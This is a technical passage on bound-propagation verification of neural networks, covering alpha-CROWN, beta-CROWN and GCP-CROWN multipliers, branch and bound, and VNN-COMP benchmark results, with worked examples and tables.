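Adam rescales the derivatives, so its first step moves each slope by about the step size. In the example, this takes the slopes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), where the bound falls to −0.70. The second step brings them back to about (0.26, 0.26), where the bound is 0.026, which proves the property.

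According to the documentation page, the library by default starts saving the best bound only halfway through the run, so it may not record a peak that the ascent reaches earlier. The page also misstates CROWN's rule by setting the lower slope to 1 when the upper line's slope exceeds 1. This never happens for an unstable neuron, because u/(u − l) is always below 1. The threshold should be 1/2, which corresponds to u = |l|.

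Any slopes in [0, 1] give a valid bound, so the program that finds them does not need to be trusted. In TorchLean's *α-CROWN configuration*, Lean stores the slopes and the lines they define, and a separate optimizer may tune the slopes before Lean replays the certificate.

### Many problems in one pass

A backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. It has one row of coefficients for each output it bounds. Adding rows for more outputs, images or branch-and-bound subproblems does not change the sequence of operations, so one GPU can handle hundreds of problems together.

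Gradient ascent can also run on a batch of problems at once. Automatic differentiation differentiates a single number, so implementations add up the bounds in the batch and differentiate the sum. If each problem has its own slopes, each slope affects only one bound, and the derivative of the sum with respect to that slope equals the derivative of that bound. Differentiating the sum once therefore gives the correct gradient for every problem.

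Storing separate slopes for each output takes memory. In a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, all unstable, each output needs up to 500 slopes, so the nine rival classes of a ten-class problem need up to 4,500. The number grows much faster if the verifier also tunes slopes for the intermediate bounds, because every hidden neuron then counts as an output with its own slopes in all earlier layers. This adds 100 × (100 + 200 + 300 + 400) = 100,000 slopes for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds.

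Wang and colleagues estimate that a network with L layers of d neurons has on the order of L²·d² slopes. This falls to order L²·d if all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, which leaves 1,000 slopes for the lower limits in the example. auto_LiRPA offers sharing as an option for very large models, though it makes the bounds slightly looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that in branch and bound, these slopes, not the network's weights, limit the size of network that fits in GPU memory.

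### Fastened CROWN and other activation functions

*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) used projected gradient descent to choose the relaxation lines a year before Xu and colleagues tuned the slopes.

If each activation has a single line below it and a single line above it, and every bound uses the same lines, CROWN's pass already returns the optimum of the resulting linear program, so a linear programming solver can tighten the bounds only if the lines change. Lyu and colleagues therefore optimized a separate set of lines in the earlier layers for each neuron they bounded. For ReLU, the variable is the slope of the lower line, in [0, 1], as in alpha-CROWN. For sigmoid and tanh, it is the point where a line touches the curve.

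They measured the largest perturbation that each method could certify, and timed their method and the linear program on the same single CPU. The LP method could use two lower lines for each ReLU and up to three lines on each side of a sigmoid. The results in the maximum norm include:

| Network | CROWN | Fastened CROWN | LP | Time per image, Fastened CROWN | Time per image, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
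| Sensor data, 12 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 0.2740 | 4.4 s | 9.5 s |
| Sensor data, 12 layers of 20, sigmoid | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 0.1081 | 8.7 s | 153 s |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100, ReLU | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10.4 s | 446 s |
| MNIST, 7 layers of 100, ReLU | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | none | 44.9 s | over 10,000 s |

On ReLU networks, the linear program usually certified a slightly larger radius than the tuned slopes but took much longer. On sigmoid networks, the tuned lines usually did better, probably because the linear program represents the curve with three fixed lines, which fit it less well than a tangent that can move. The linear program was unusable on CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer. Tuning increased the certified radius by 1% to 9% in the maximum norm for the ReLU networks and by 18% to 38% for the sigmoid networks.

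Fastened CROWN already used the central idea of alpha-CROWN, but it optimized the bounds of neurons one at a time or, on larger networks, in groups. Xu and colleagues ran the optimization in large GPU batches and used it inside branch and bound, where a verifier has to bound thousands of similar subproblems.

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) introduces SLiR, which verified more instances than alpha-CROWN both before and after optimization, even for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU for which alpha-CROWN has a custom relaxation. On MNIST, SLiR was mostly 1.4 to 1.9 times slower. Optimization significantly increased the number of verified instances, more so on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

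### The 2020 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested the method in branch and bound on three robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, called Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756). Each task was to prove that no perturbation up to a given size makes the network score one particular wrong class above the correct one. The Base tasks are grouped by how long BaBSR, an earlier verifier, took on them: under 800 seconds (easy), 800 to 2,400 seconds (medium) and longer (hard).

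Every method had one CPU core and an hour per task, and those that could use a GPU had one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. BaBSR solves a linear program for each subproblem and chooses which neuron to split by a simple score. MIPplanet is a mixed-integer solver adapted to networks. GNN-online also solves linear programs, but a trained graph neural network chooses the splits. The fourth baseline combines BaBSR's splitting rule with bounds from Lagrangian decomposition on the GPU. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the share of timeouts in brackets:

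| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 523 (0%) | 1,335 (0%) | 2,875 (35.2%) | 3,326 (50.3%) | 2,855 (54.0%) |
| MIPplanet | 1,462 (16.5%) | 1,912 (43.5%) | 2,172 (46.2%) | 3,088 (79.4%) | 2,843 (73.6%) |
| GNN-online | 207 (0%) | 638 (0.4%) | 1,255 (15.6%) | 1,642 (19.0%) | 1,846 (18.4%) |
| Decomposition | 15.7 (0%) | 51.9 (0.4%) | 628 (13.4%) | 511 (11.4%) | 230 (4.4%) |
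| Optimized slopes | 11.9 (0%) | 42.0 (0%) | 634 (13.0%) | 375 (8.5%) | 81.6 (1.6%) |

Optimized slopes were 44 times faster than BaBSR on the easy Base tasks and 35 times faster on the Deep network, but only 4.5 times faster on the hard Base tasks. Their advantage over Lagrangian decomposition was much smaller, with a tie on the hard Base tasks and a 2.8-fold speedup on the Deep network.

The verifiers with linear programs branch far less often, so the optimized slopes were faster because each bound took less time to compute. On the hard Base tasks, dividing the average time by the average number of branches gives about 6.6 milliseconds per branch for the optimized slopes and 1.3 seconds for GNN-online. On the Base and Wide networks, the optimized slopes needed more branches than decomposition but took less time for each. On the Deep network, they took more time per branch but needed only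 a fifth as many.

Xu and colleagues also separated the effect of the slopes from that of batching:

| Version | Base, easy | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 s | 2,855 s |
| Batches, fixed slopes | 587 s | 2,999 s |
| Optimized slopes, one split at a time | 94 s | 287 s |
| Optimized slopes and batches | 11.9 s | 81.6 s |

The speedup did not come from the hardware alone. Batching with fixed slopes was slower than BaBSR because the bounds were so loose that splitting barely improved them. Optimizing the slopes without batching was 5.6 times faster than BaBSR on the easy tasks and 9.9 times faster on the Deep network. The complete method was much faster than BaBSR even on a single CPU core, without a GPU.

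The 2020 verifier did not use all the information in each split and had to solve occasional linear programs to be complete. Beta-CROWN removed these limitations a few months later and was faster. The combined tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021.

### Luna

For years, the practical implementations of alpha-CROWN were all in Python. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna, a C++ version, so that verifiers in other languages can call it without starting a Python interpreter. Luna runs separate ascents for the lower and upper bounds on the output because their best slopes usually differ.

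They compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on the 11 benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025 that Luna supports, out of 16. Both tools ran 20 iterations with an initial step size of 0.5 and had 300 seconds per instance. The comparison measures the average width of the interval between the lower and upper output bounds, where narrower is better, and the running time. It does not measure how many properties each tool proves. In the table below, Luna's figure comes first in each pair, and the widths come from the GPU runs:

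| Benchmark | Width | CPU time (s) | GPU time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 863.74 / 879.27 | 1.41 / 6.19 | 3.94 / 13.06 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 4.23 / 4.23 | 44.88 / 136.59 | 13.32 / 25.37 |
| CORA (images) | 12,073.44 / 12,067.99 | 8.37 / 9.53 | 5.25 / 11.93 |
| LinearizeNN (controllers) | 43.44 / 48.35 | 2.96 / 6.59 | 4.95 / 11.92 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 18.82 / 18.82 | 0.47 / 5.10 | 2.27 / 8.38 |
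| TLL (two-level lattice networks) | 293.12 / 303.24 | 18.63 / 45.03 | 14.45 / 21.22 |

Luna was faster than auto_LiRPA on all 11 sets, on both CPU and GPU. On the CPU, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances within the limit and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, both finished every instance. Luna's widths on the GPU were smaller on six sets, equal on four and 0.05% larger on one.

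Start-up time explains much of the speed difference on small networks. On two tiny test networks, Luna took 0.53 seconds in total and auto_LiRPA took about 4.8, nearly all of which auto_LiRPA spent loading Python and PyTorch. Start-up accounts for the whole CPU gap on SafeNLP. Subtracting it from the CPU times on CORA leaves roughly 7.8 seconds for Luna and 4.7 for auto_LiRPA, so auto_LiRPA's computation was probably faster there. On CIFAR-100 and TLL, Luna's advantage is far larger than the start-up time. A verifier that stays loaded during a long branch and bound starts only once, so it would gain less from Luna than the averages suggest.

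Both tools ran slower on the GPU than on 40 CPU cores for ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN and SafeNLP, whose networks are small or have few inputs. Running one small instance at a time leaves most of a GPU idle, which is why batching matters so much in branch and bound.

The differences in width are harder to interpret. Apart from the number of iterations and the step size, each tool ran with its default settings. Luna also tunes the slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds, while auto_LiRPA's documentation lists those bounds as fixed by default. This may explain part of Luna's advantage. LeCates and Wu attribute the scatter on ACAS Xu to the optimization. For two of the benchmark's properties, the bounds are small and the objective is nearly flat around the optimum, so small differences in the order of operations or in how gradients accumulate lead the two programs to different local optima.

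## Multipliers for split neurons: beta-CROWN

Even the best slopes leave some properties undecided because the relaxation itself is too loose. Branch and bound then divides the problem into subproblems with tighter relaxations. For ReLU networks, it usually splits on one unstable neuron, whose input z is at least 0 in one subproblem and negative in the other, so the neuron is linear in both. The split also adds a constraint that alpha-CROWN does not use. Beta-CROWN (Wang et al., 2021) gives that constraint a Lagrange multiplier β and tunes β together with the slopes.

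### Branch and bound on ReLU neurons

The procedure keeps a list of subproblems that it has not yet proved:

1. Compute the intermediate bounds and a lower bound for the whole problem. If the lower bound is positive, stop. Otherwise, put the problem on the list.
2. Take a batch of subproblems off the list and choose an unstable neuron in each.
3. Split each subproblem in two, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0, and bound all the new subproblems together.
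4. Drop every subproblem with a positive bound and return the others to the list.
5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty, which proves the property, or until the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time or memory.

Each backward pass also yields the input that minimizes its linear function. The verifier runs the real network on that input, and a negative output disproves the property. If the verifier stops early, the smallest bound on the list is still a valid lower bound for the whole region.

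Splitting N unstable neurons produces up to 2^N subproblems, so the choice of which neuron to split matters. BaBSR's score estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few neurons that BaBSR ranks highest, bounds their subproblems with a quick backward pass, and picks the best neuron.

A verifier can also split the input box, which needs no multiplier because the backward pass minimizes over the smaller box directly. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe this approach for control problems, where one GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Input splitting works best when the network has few inputs. An image has thousands, and halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bound, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split neurons.

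### What a plain backward pass leaves out

A network with one input shows the problem. Let

h(x) = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.25, with z1 = z2 = x and x in [−1, 1].

The two ReLUs are separate neurons that receive the same value, so h is always 0.25 and the property h > 0 holds. The relaxation treats the neurons separately. Neuron 1 has positive weight and gets the lower line α·x, while neuron 2 has negative weight and gets the upper line 0.5·(x + 1). The result is

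h ≥ (α − 0.5)·x − 0.25,

whose minimum over the box is −0.25 − |α − 0.5|. The best slope is 0.5, which gives −0.25. This is also the LP bound, so no choice of slope can prove the property.

Splitting neuron 1 gives two cases. If z1 ≥ 0, its ReLU returns x, and the linear function becomes 0.5·x − 0.25. Its minimum over the box is −0.75, at x = −1. If z1 < 0, the ReLU returns 0, and the function −0.5·x − 0.25 also has a minimum of −0.75, at x = 1. Both bounds are worse than the bound before the split. The pass replaced the ReLU with the right linear piece but still minimized over the whole box, so each minimum lies at an input that the split has excluded.

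### The β term

Suppose the pass reaches a split neuron whose ReLU has weight w. In the subproblem with z ≥ 0, the ReLU contributes w·z. Writing the constraint as −z ≤ 0 and pricing it with β ≥ 0 adds −β·z, so the contribution becomes

(w − β)·z.

In the subproblem with z < 0, the ReLU contributes nothing. The constraint, relaxed to z ≤ 0, adds the term β·z. The pass then continues to the previous layer as usual, with the changed coefficient of z.

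By weak duality, for any β ≥ 0, minimizing over the whole box gives a valid lower bound for the subproblem. The linear function may exceed the network's output at excluded inputs, but the bound only needs to hold on the subproblem.

Wang and colleagues collect the terms from all layers and obtain a linear function of the form

(a + P·β)·x + q·β + c,

where β is now the vector of all multipliers. P and q describe how the input of each split neuron depends on x, after relaxation of the layers in between. For a box with centre x̂ and half-width ε, the bound is

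a·x̂ + c + (Pᵀ·x̂ + q)·β − ε·‖a + P·β‖₁.

Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary backward pass. With the lines held fixed, the bound is concave in β.

For a split z ≥ 0, the derivative of the bound with respect to the multiplier β is −z, evaluated at the input where the linear function is smallest. If that input violates the split, the derivative is positive and the ascent raises β, which makes the minimization less likely to select inputs that the split excludes. If a step would make β negative, β is set to zero; it has no upper limit. Each step also updates the slopes of the remaining unstable neurons, which stay within [0, 1].

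In the example, the subproblem with z1 ≥ 0 now has the linear function (0.5 − β)·x − 0.25 and the bound −0.25 − |0.5 − β|. At β = 0, the minimizing input is x = −1 and the derivative of the bound with respect to β is 1. A step of 0.5 reaches β = 0.5, which restores the bound to −0.25. The other subproblem has the same best multiplier and the same bound.

The split has not yet improved the bound, since −0.25 was already achievable without it. The remaining looseness comes from neuron 2, whose upper line is 0.5 above the ReLU at x = 0, a point that both subproblems reach.

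### The linear program with split constraints

Wang and colleagues prove that, with fixed intermediate bounds, the best beta-CROWN bound over all slopes in [0, 1] and all β ≥ 0 equals the optimum of a linear program (LP). This LP uses the triangle relaxation for each unsplit unstable neuron. For each split neuron, it uses either h = z with z ≥ 0, or h = 0 with z ≤ 0. The earlier result that CROWN evaluates the dual of the LP is the special case with no splits.

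The proof extends the Wong–Kolter dual network. At a neuron split to z ≥ 0, the dual value becomes ν = ν̂ + β, and at one split to z < 0, it becomes ν = −β. The other rules are unchanged. The slopes and β are therefore dual variables of the linear program, and its optimal dual solution gives values for both.

Earlier verifiers solved this linear program for each subproblem. By the theorem, backward passes with tuned multipliers can give the same bound, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a GPU can run these passes for thousands of subproblems at once. The two bounds are equal only at the optimum, and after a limited number of ascent steps the bound from the backward passes is usually somewhat lower.

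### Why completeness depends on β

Splitting neuron 2 as well leaves no ReLU in the example to relax:

| Subproblem | Linear function | Bound with β = 0 | Best bound with β |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 < 0 | x + 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| z1 < 0, z2 ≥ 0 | −x + 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| z1 < 0, z2 < 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the two mixed subproblems, a multiplier of 1 on neuron 1 cancels the coefficient of x and raises the bound to 0.25.

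Without multipliers, the verifier cannot prove the property, because its bound is −0.75 and it has no neuron left to split. It cannot find a counterexample either, because none exists. This is why Xu and colleagues' verifier needed occasional linear programs.

With multipliers, branch and bound is complete. Once every unstable neuron is split, the network is linear on the subproblem and the split constraints are linear in the input. No slopes remain, so the bound is concave in β, and ascent with a line search for the step size converges to the subproblem's exact minimum. Most runs finish or time out long before they have split every neuron, so in practice β is useful mainly because it tightens the bounds of partly split subproblems.

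### Refreshing the intermediate bounds

The example needed the second split only because the verifier kept [−1, 1] as the range of z2 instead of recomputing it after the first split. In the subproblem with z1 ≥ 0, x lies in [0, 1], so z2 does too. Neuron 2 is then stable and on, and h is exactly x − x + 0.25 = 0.25. In the other subproblem, neuron 2 is off and h is again 0.25.

A plain backward pass does not give the new range, because the minimum of z2 = x over the whole box is still −1. With a multiplier β on the split, the function becomes (1 − β)·x, and β = 1 gives the correct lower limit of 0. Beta-CROWN can tighten intermediate bounds in this way, using separate slopes and multipliers for those bounds.

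Wang and colleagues found that repeating this for all hidden neurons in every subproblem was too slow, so they computed the intermediate bounds once at the start and updated only the split neuron's bounds after each split. The other bounds stayed looser than necessary, but the verifier could process many more subproblems in the same time, which helped on most of their networks.

Later versions of the tool recover some of this lost tightness. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers describe Clip-and-Verify, a step that tightens intermediate bounds during branch and bound and removes parts of subproblems that it has already proved safe. They report that it cut both problem size and running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system is stable.

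### Infeasible subproblems

Some splits contradict each other, so no input satisfies them all. The mixed subproblems in the table are nearly contradictory. If z2 < 0 is relaxed to z2 ≤ 0, they contain only the point x = 0, so the bound stops at h(0) = 0.25.

If the constraints conflict by a margin, the bound has no such ceiling. Suppose neuron 2 received x − 0.5 instead of x. The subproblem with z1 < 0 and z2 ≥ 0 would then require x to be both negative and at least 0.5. Its bound is

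0.75 + 0.5·β2 − |β1 − β2 − 1|.

The bound is −0.25 when both multipliers are zero. Setting β1 = β2 + 1 removes the last term, and the bound then grows without limit as β2 increases. At β2 = 1 it is 1.25, although this version of h never exceeds 0.75 in the box. By duality theory, a minimization problem with no feasible point can have an unbounded dual, as happens here.

A lower bound above a value that the network attains in the region would thus reveal the contradiction. For robustness properties, the verifier doesn't need a separate test, because it drops any subproblem once its bound is positive. If the ascent stops before the bound becomes positive, the empty subproblem stays on the list and wastes time, but it can't cause a false proof.

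### From parent to child

A subproblem keeps all its parent's split constraints and adds one more, so the parent's slopes and multipliers remain valid for the child, and only the newly split neuron needs a new multiplier. Wang and colleagues do not specify its starting value in their paper, but we can work out the possible choices algebraically.

Starting β at zero is always valid, but the child's bound can then start far below its parent's, as with −0.75 and −0.25 in the example. If the neuron had a positive weight w and slope α in the parent, a better start is β = (1 − α)·w in the child with z ≥ 0 and β = α·w in the child with z < 0. These values give z the same coefficient, α·w, as in the parent. The rest of the pass is then identical, so the child starts at the parent's bound. With w = 1 and α = 0.5, both children start at β = 0.5, which is already the best value.

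If w was negative, the parent used the upper line. No nonnegative multiplier reproduces that line, so zero is the natural starting value. In either case, the parent's bound is also valid for the child, because the child's region lies inside the parent's. The verifier can therefore keep the larger of the two bounds. A good starting value helps because each subproblem gets few ascent steps, 20 in the published experiments.

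### The complete-verification experiments

Wang and colleagues tested 100 properties on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, the same Base, Wide and Deep architectures that Xu and colleagues had used, with a limit of one hour per property. Beta-CROWN ran on one Nvidia RTX 3090 with batches of 1,024 subproblems. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the share of timeouts in brackets:

| Bounding method | Splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
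|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| Lagrangian decomposition | BaBSR | 808 (20%) | 506 (10%) | 266 (4%) |
| Optimized slopes (Xu and colleagues) | BaBSR | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| Lagrangian decomposition | FSB | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) |
| Beta-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
| Beta-CROWN | FSB | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

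The figures for the other methods come from their own authors, so hardware and implementation explain part of the differences. Timeouts also dominate the averages. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three on the Base network account for 108 seconds of beta-CROWN's 118-second average, and the 97 solved properties took about 10 seconds each.

The multipliers reduce the number of branches most clearly on the Deep network, where, with the BaBSR rule, optimized slopes alone needed 2,455 branches on average and beta-CROWN needed 205. On the Base network, beta-CROWN with FSB explored more branches than the slopes-only method, about 208,000 compared with 120,000, but took a sixth of the time.

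The GPU accounts for only part of beta-CROWN's speed. On a single CPU core, beta-CROWN averaged 249 seconds on the Base network, less than decomposition with FSB took on a GPU. The GPU version explored 26 times as many branches as the CPU version but solved only one more property out of 100, so the extra speed helped very little on the hardest properties. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues found that tuning β mattered more than tuning the slopes, and that tuning both worked best.

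A second experiment isolates β better, because both versions used the same code. It stopped branch and bound after three minutes and counted the share of 200 test images that each version had verified. The linear program in the table used intermediate bounds from tuned slopes and did no branching. The last column is an upper limit, the share of images on which an attack failed. Average times are in brackets:

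| Network | Linear program | Branch and bound, β off | Branch and bound with β | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, adversarial training | 14.0% | 66.0% (49 s) | 70.5% (21 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, larger, adversarial training | 21.5% | 38.5% (64 s) | 46.5% (32 s) | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial training | 36.0% | 41.5% (14 s) | 44.0% (5.8 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small, mixed training | 25.0% | 33.0% (79 s) | 41.5% (50 s) | 53.0% |

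β raised the verified share on six of the seven networks in the experiment and left it unchanged on the other. However, most of the improvement over a single linear program came from branching, and β added 2.5 to 8.5 points in the rows above. Beta-CROWN also verified more images in far less time than a semidefinite method on all seven networks.

### The competition record

The beta-CROWN code became the basis of alpha-beta-CROWN, the long-standing winner of VNN-COMP. The competition scores each benchmark separately and gives the best tool on it 100 points, so the totals depend on the number of benchmarks and aren't comparable from year to year. The latest results are:

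| Year and track | alpha-beta-CROWN | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, regular, exact counterexamples | 1,566.9 | NeuralSAT, 1,430.2 |
| 2025, regular, counterexamples within 10⁻⁶ | 1,600.0 | NeuralSAT, 1,360.1 |
| 2026, regular | 2,344.0 | Vibecheck, 2,278.6 |
| 2026, extended | 600.0 | Vibecheck, 574.0 |

The regular track covers benchmarks that at least half the teams voted for, and the extended track covers the rest. In 2025 the regular track had 16 benchmarks, so a score of 1,600.0 means alpha-beta-CROWN was best or tied for best on every one.

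Its lead narrowed in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, it solved 3,164 regular-track instances with one incorrect result, while Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University, solved 3,108 with none. Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning they wrote it largely by directing AI coding tools.

These scores measure the whole tool, which also adds cutting planes and solves some small networks with a mixed-integer solver, so they don't measure how much β contributes. But the best tools in both years all ran bound propagation on GPUs inside branch and bound.

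Ladner and colleagues also report where this design still struggles. One of the 2026 benchmarks draws on six image classifiers that a team member had trained for certification. On 10,000 properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000. Nearly half of those timeouts came from a single network, a wide CIFAR-10 classifier at radius 2/255:

| CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
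|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but its increase in timeouts is larger than its drop in certified images. It may therefore be just as robust, with the verifier as the limiting factor.

### Splits on other quantities

A multiplier can incorporate any linear constraint on a network's values into the bound, so branch and bound can split on more than the sign of a neuron's input. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, verify neural network controllers together with the physical systems they steer. They unroll the control loop over several time steps into one graph, and their branch and bound splits both the controller's neurons and the range of the system's state at intermediate steps.

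Other work splits on the difference between two runs of a network. This helps with properties such as global robustness, which requires that whenever any two inputs in a region differ by at most ε, their outputs differ by at most δ. Both inputs can vary, whereas ordinary robustness fixes one of them. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier for such properties.

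SABRE works with two copies of the network and tracks, for each neuron, the difference Δz between its inputs in the two runs and the difference Δh between its outputs. If Δz lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

l·(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u·(Δz − l)/(u − l).

Earlier branch-and-bound methods for such problems split individual neurons, which makes one run's ReLU linear. SABRE splits on the sign of Δz instead. If Δz ≥ 0, then Δh lies between 0 and Δz, and if Δz < 0, it lies between Δz and 0. Each case confines (Δz, Δh) to a triangle much smaller than the region between the two lines above. To choose which neuron to split, SABRE uses the terms of a Lagrangian dual to estimate how much each split would tighten the bound on the output difference.

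However, SABRE is incomplete because some looseness remains no matter how many splits the verifier makes. A ReLU becomes linear once the sign of its input is known, but Δh can still take any value in its triangle after the sign of Δz is known. Fukuda and colleagues report that SABRE nevertheless solved more of 817 problems from aircraft collision avoidance and image classification than the methods that split individual neurons, and did so faster.

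Standard tools may soon have to handle more properties that apply a network more than once. The competition's old specification format could not express such properties, but its replacement, VNN-LIB 2.0, can declare several networks in one property. In 2026, every regular-track benchmark came with a version in the new format.

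## Multipliers for cutting planes: GCP-CROWN and BICCOS

A split adds a constraint but doubles the number of subproblems. A verifier can also add constraints that hold over the whole input region, without splitting anything. In the one-input network used to explain split multipliers,

h(x) = r1 − r2 + 0.25,

r1 and r2 are the outputs of two ReLUs that both receive x, with x in [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of −0.25 because, at x = 0, it allows r2 = 0.5 together with r1 = 0. In the real network the two outputs are always equal, so r2 ≤ r1 for every input. An inequality like this is a cutting plane, or cut: a linear constraint that every real state of the network satisfies and some point of the relaxation violates.

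The cut enters the bound through a multiplier γ ≥ 0, which prices the violation r2 − r1:

h + γ·(r2 − r1) = (1 − γ)·r1 − (1 − γ)·r2 + 0.25.

A backward pass on the right-hand side, with slope 0.5 for the lower line, gives the bound 0.25 − 0.5·|1 − γ|. At γ = 0 this is the old bound of −0.25. At γ = 1 the two neurons cancel before the pass relaxes either of them, and the bound is 0.25, the true minimum.

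### Cuts in the backward pass

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended this step to any linear inequality over any neurons in any layers. Their method, GCP-CROWN, also accepts cuts that mention whether a neuron is on or off. The exact encoding of an unstable ReLU as an integer program has an indicator s, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

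r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u·s,  r ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

If s can take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from these inequalities gives the triangle again. The indicator therefore makes no difference until a cut includes it.

A general cut has the form p·z + g·r + q·s ≤ d, summed over neurons. The pass adds γ times the difference between the two sides to the function it is bounding. For an unstable neuron whose output has weight w, this has four effects:

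1. The weight of r becomes w' = w + γ·g.
2. If w' ≥ 0, the pass uses the lower line α·z as usual. The indicator has cost κ = γ·q and is free to be 0 or 1, so it adds the smaller of κ and 0.
3. If w' < 0, the pass uses an upper line whose slope now depends on κ.
4. The coefficient of z increases by γ·p.

The cut also adds the constant −γ·d. A split constraint z ≥ 0 is the special case p = −1 with everything else zero, so GCP-CROWN generalizes beta-CROWN.

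The third effect is new. Two constraints limit r from above, and the pass has to divide the weight |w'| between them. If π goes to r ≤ z − l·(1 − s) and the rest to r ≤ u·s, then r cancels and leaves

−π·z + π·l + s·[κ − u·|w'| + (u − l)·π].

Minimizing over s adds the bracket if it is negative and 0 otherwise. A larger π lowers the term π·l but raises the bracket, and the best value is the one at which the bracket reaches zero, as long as π stays between 0 and |w'|:

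| Indicator cost κ | π | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| between l·\|w'\| and u·\|w'\| | (u·\|w'\| − κ)/(u − l) | π·l |
| above u·\|w'\| | 0 | 0 |
| below l·\|w'\| | \|w'\| | κ |

With κ = 0, this is the ordinary upper line with slope u/(u − l). A positive κ flattens the line, and a negative κ steepens it.

The main theorem in the GCP-CROWN paper has +κ in the formula for π, but the paper's lemma and the later work on BICCOS give −κ. When κ is negative, the theorem's version can overstate the constant by up to 2·|κ|, so the resulting bound may be false.

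Every γ ≥ 0 and every slope in [0, 1] gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent tunes them together, as in beta-CROWN. The best bound can still be looser than that of the linear program with the same cuts, because the formula for π is based only on the neuron's own constant and leaves out the effect of π on earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues note that also optimizing π would close this gap.

### Earlier solvers with constraints on one layer

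Before GCP-CROWN, dual solvers used narrower families of cuts. One family comes from Anderson and colleagues' 2020 relaxation, which treats a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. For r = ReLU(x1 + x2) with both inputs in [−1, 1], the triangle relaxation allows r = 1 at the point (1, −1) because it depends only on the sum x1 + x2. The inequality r ≤ x2 + 1 holds for all inputs in this range and forces r to 0 at that point.

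Each subset I of a neuron's inputs yields one such inequality:

r ≤ Σ_{j in I} W_j·(x_j − L_j·(1 − s)) + s·(b + Σ_{j not in I} W_j·U_j),

where L_j and U_j are the ends of x_j's range that make W_j·x_j smallest and largest. A neuron with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ subsets, so no solver can list them all. Finding the most violated inequality at a given point is nevertheless fast. Each input contributes one term if it is in I and another if it is not, and the solver simply picks the smaller term for each input.

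De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) built two solvers on this search in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*. One of them, Active Set, starts with the multipliers of the ordinary triangle relaxation and runs supergradient ascent. After a fixed number of steps, it finds the most violated inequality for every neuron at the current minimizing values, adds multipliers for these inequalities, and continues. All other multipliers stay at zero, which is always admissible, so the bound is valid at every step. Memory and time per iteration grow with the number of inequalities added.

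The second solver, Saddle Point, avoids this growth. The bound depends on the multipliers only through a few sums per neuron, so the solver stores those sums. It updates them with Frank–Wolfe steps, each of which changes very few multipliers. This requires a cap on the total of each neuron's multipliers. The solver sets the cap by a heuristic, and a cap that is too low makes the bound looser.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents MN-BaB, which uses constraints on small groups of neurons in the same layer. MN-BaB takes these constraints from PRIMA, an earlier verifier that relaxes such groups jointly, and gives each constraint a multiplier in the backward pass. The multipliers also guide branching. Because a large multiplier indicates a constraint that strongly affects the bound, MN-BaB scores each neuron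 by the sum of the multipliers on its constraints, weighted by the neuron's coefficients. It then adjusts the score for how much computation splitting that neuron would cause.

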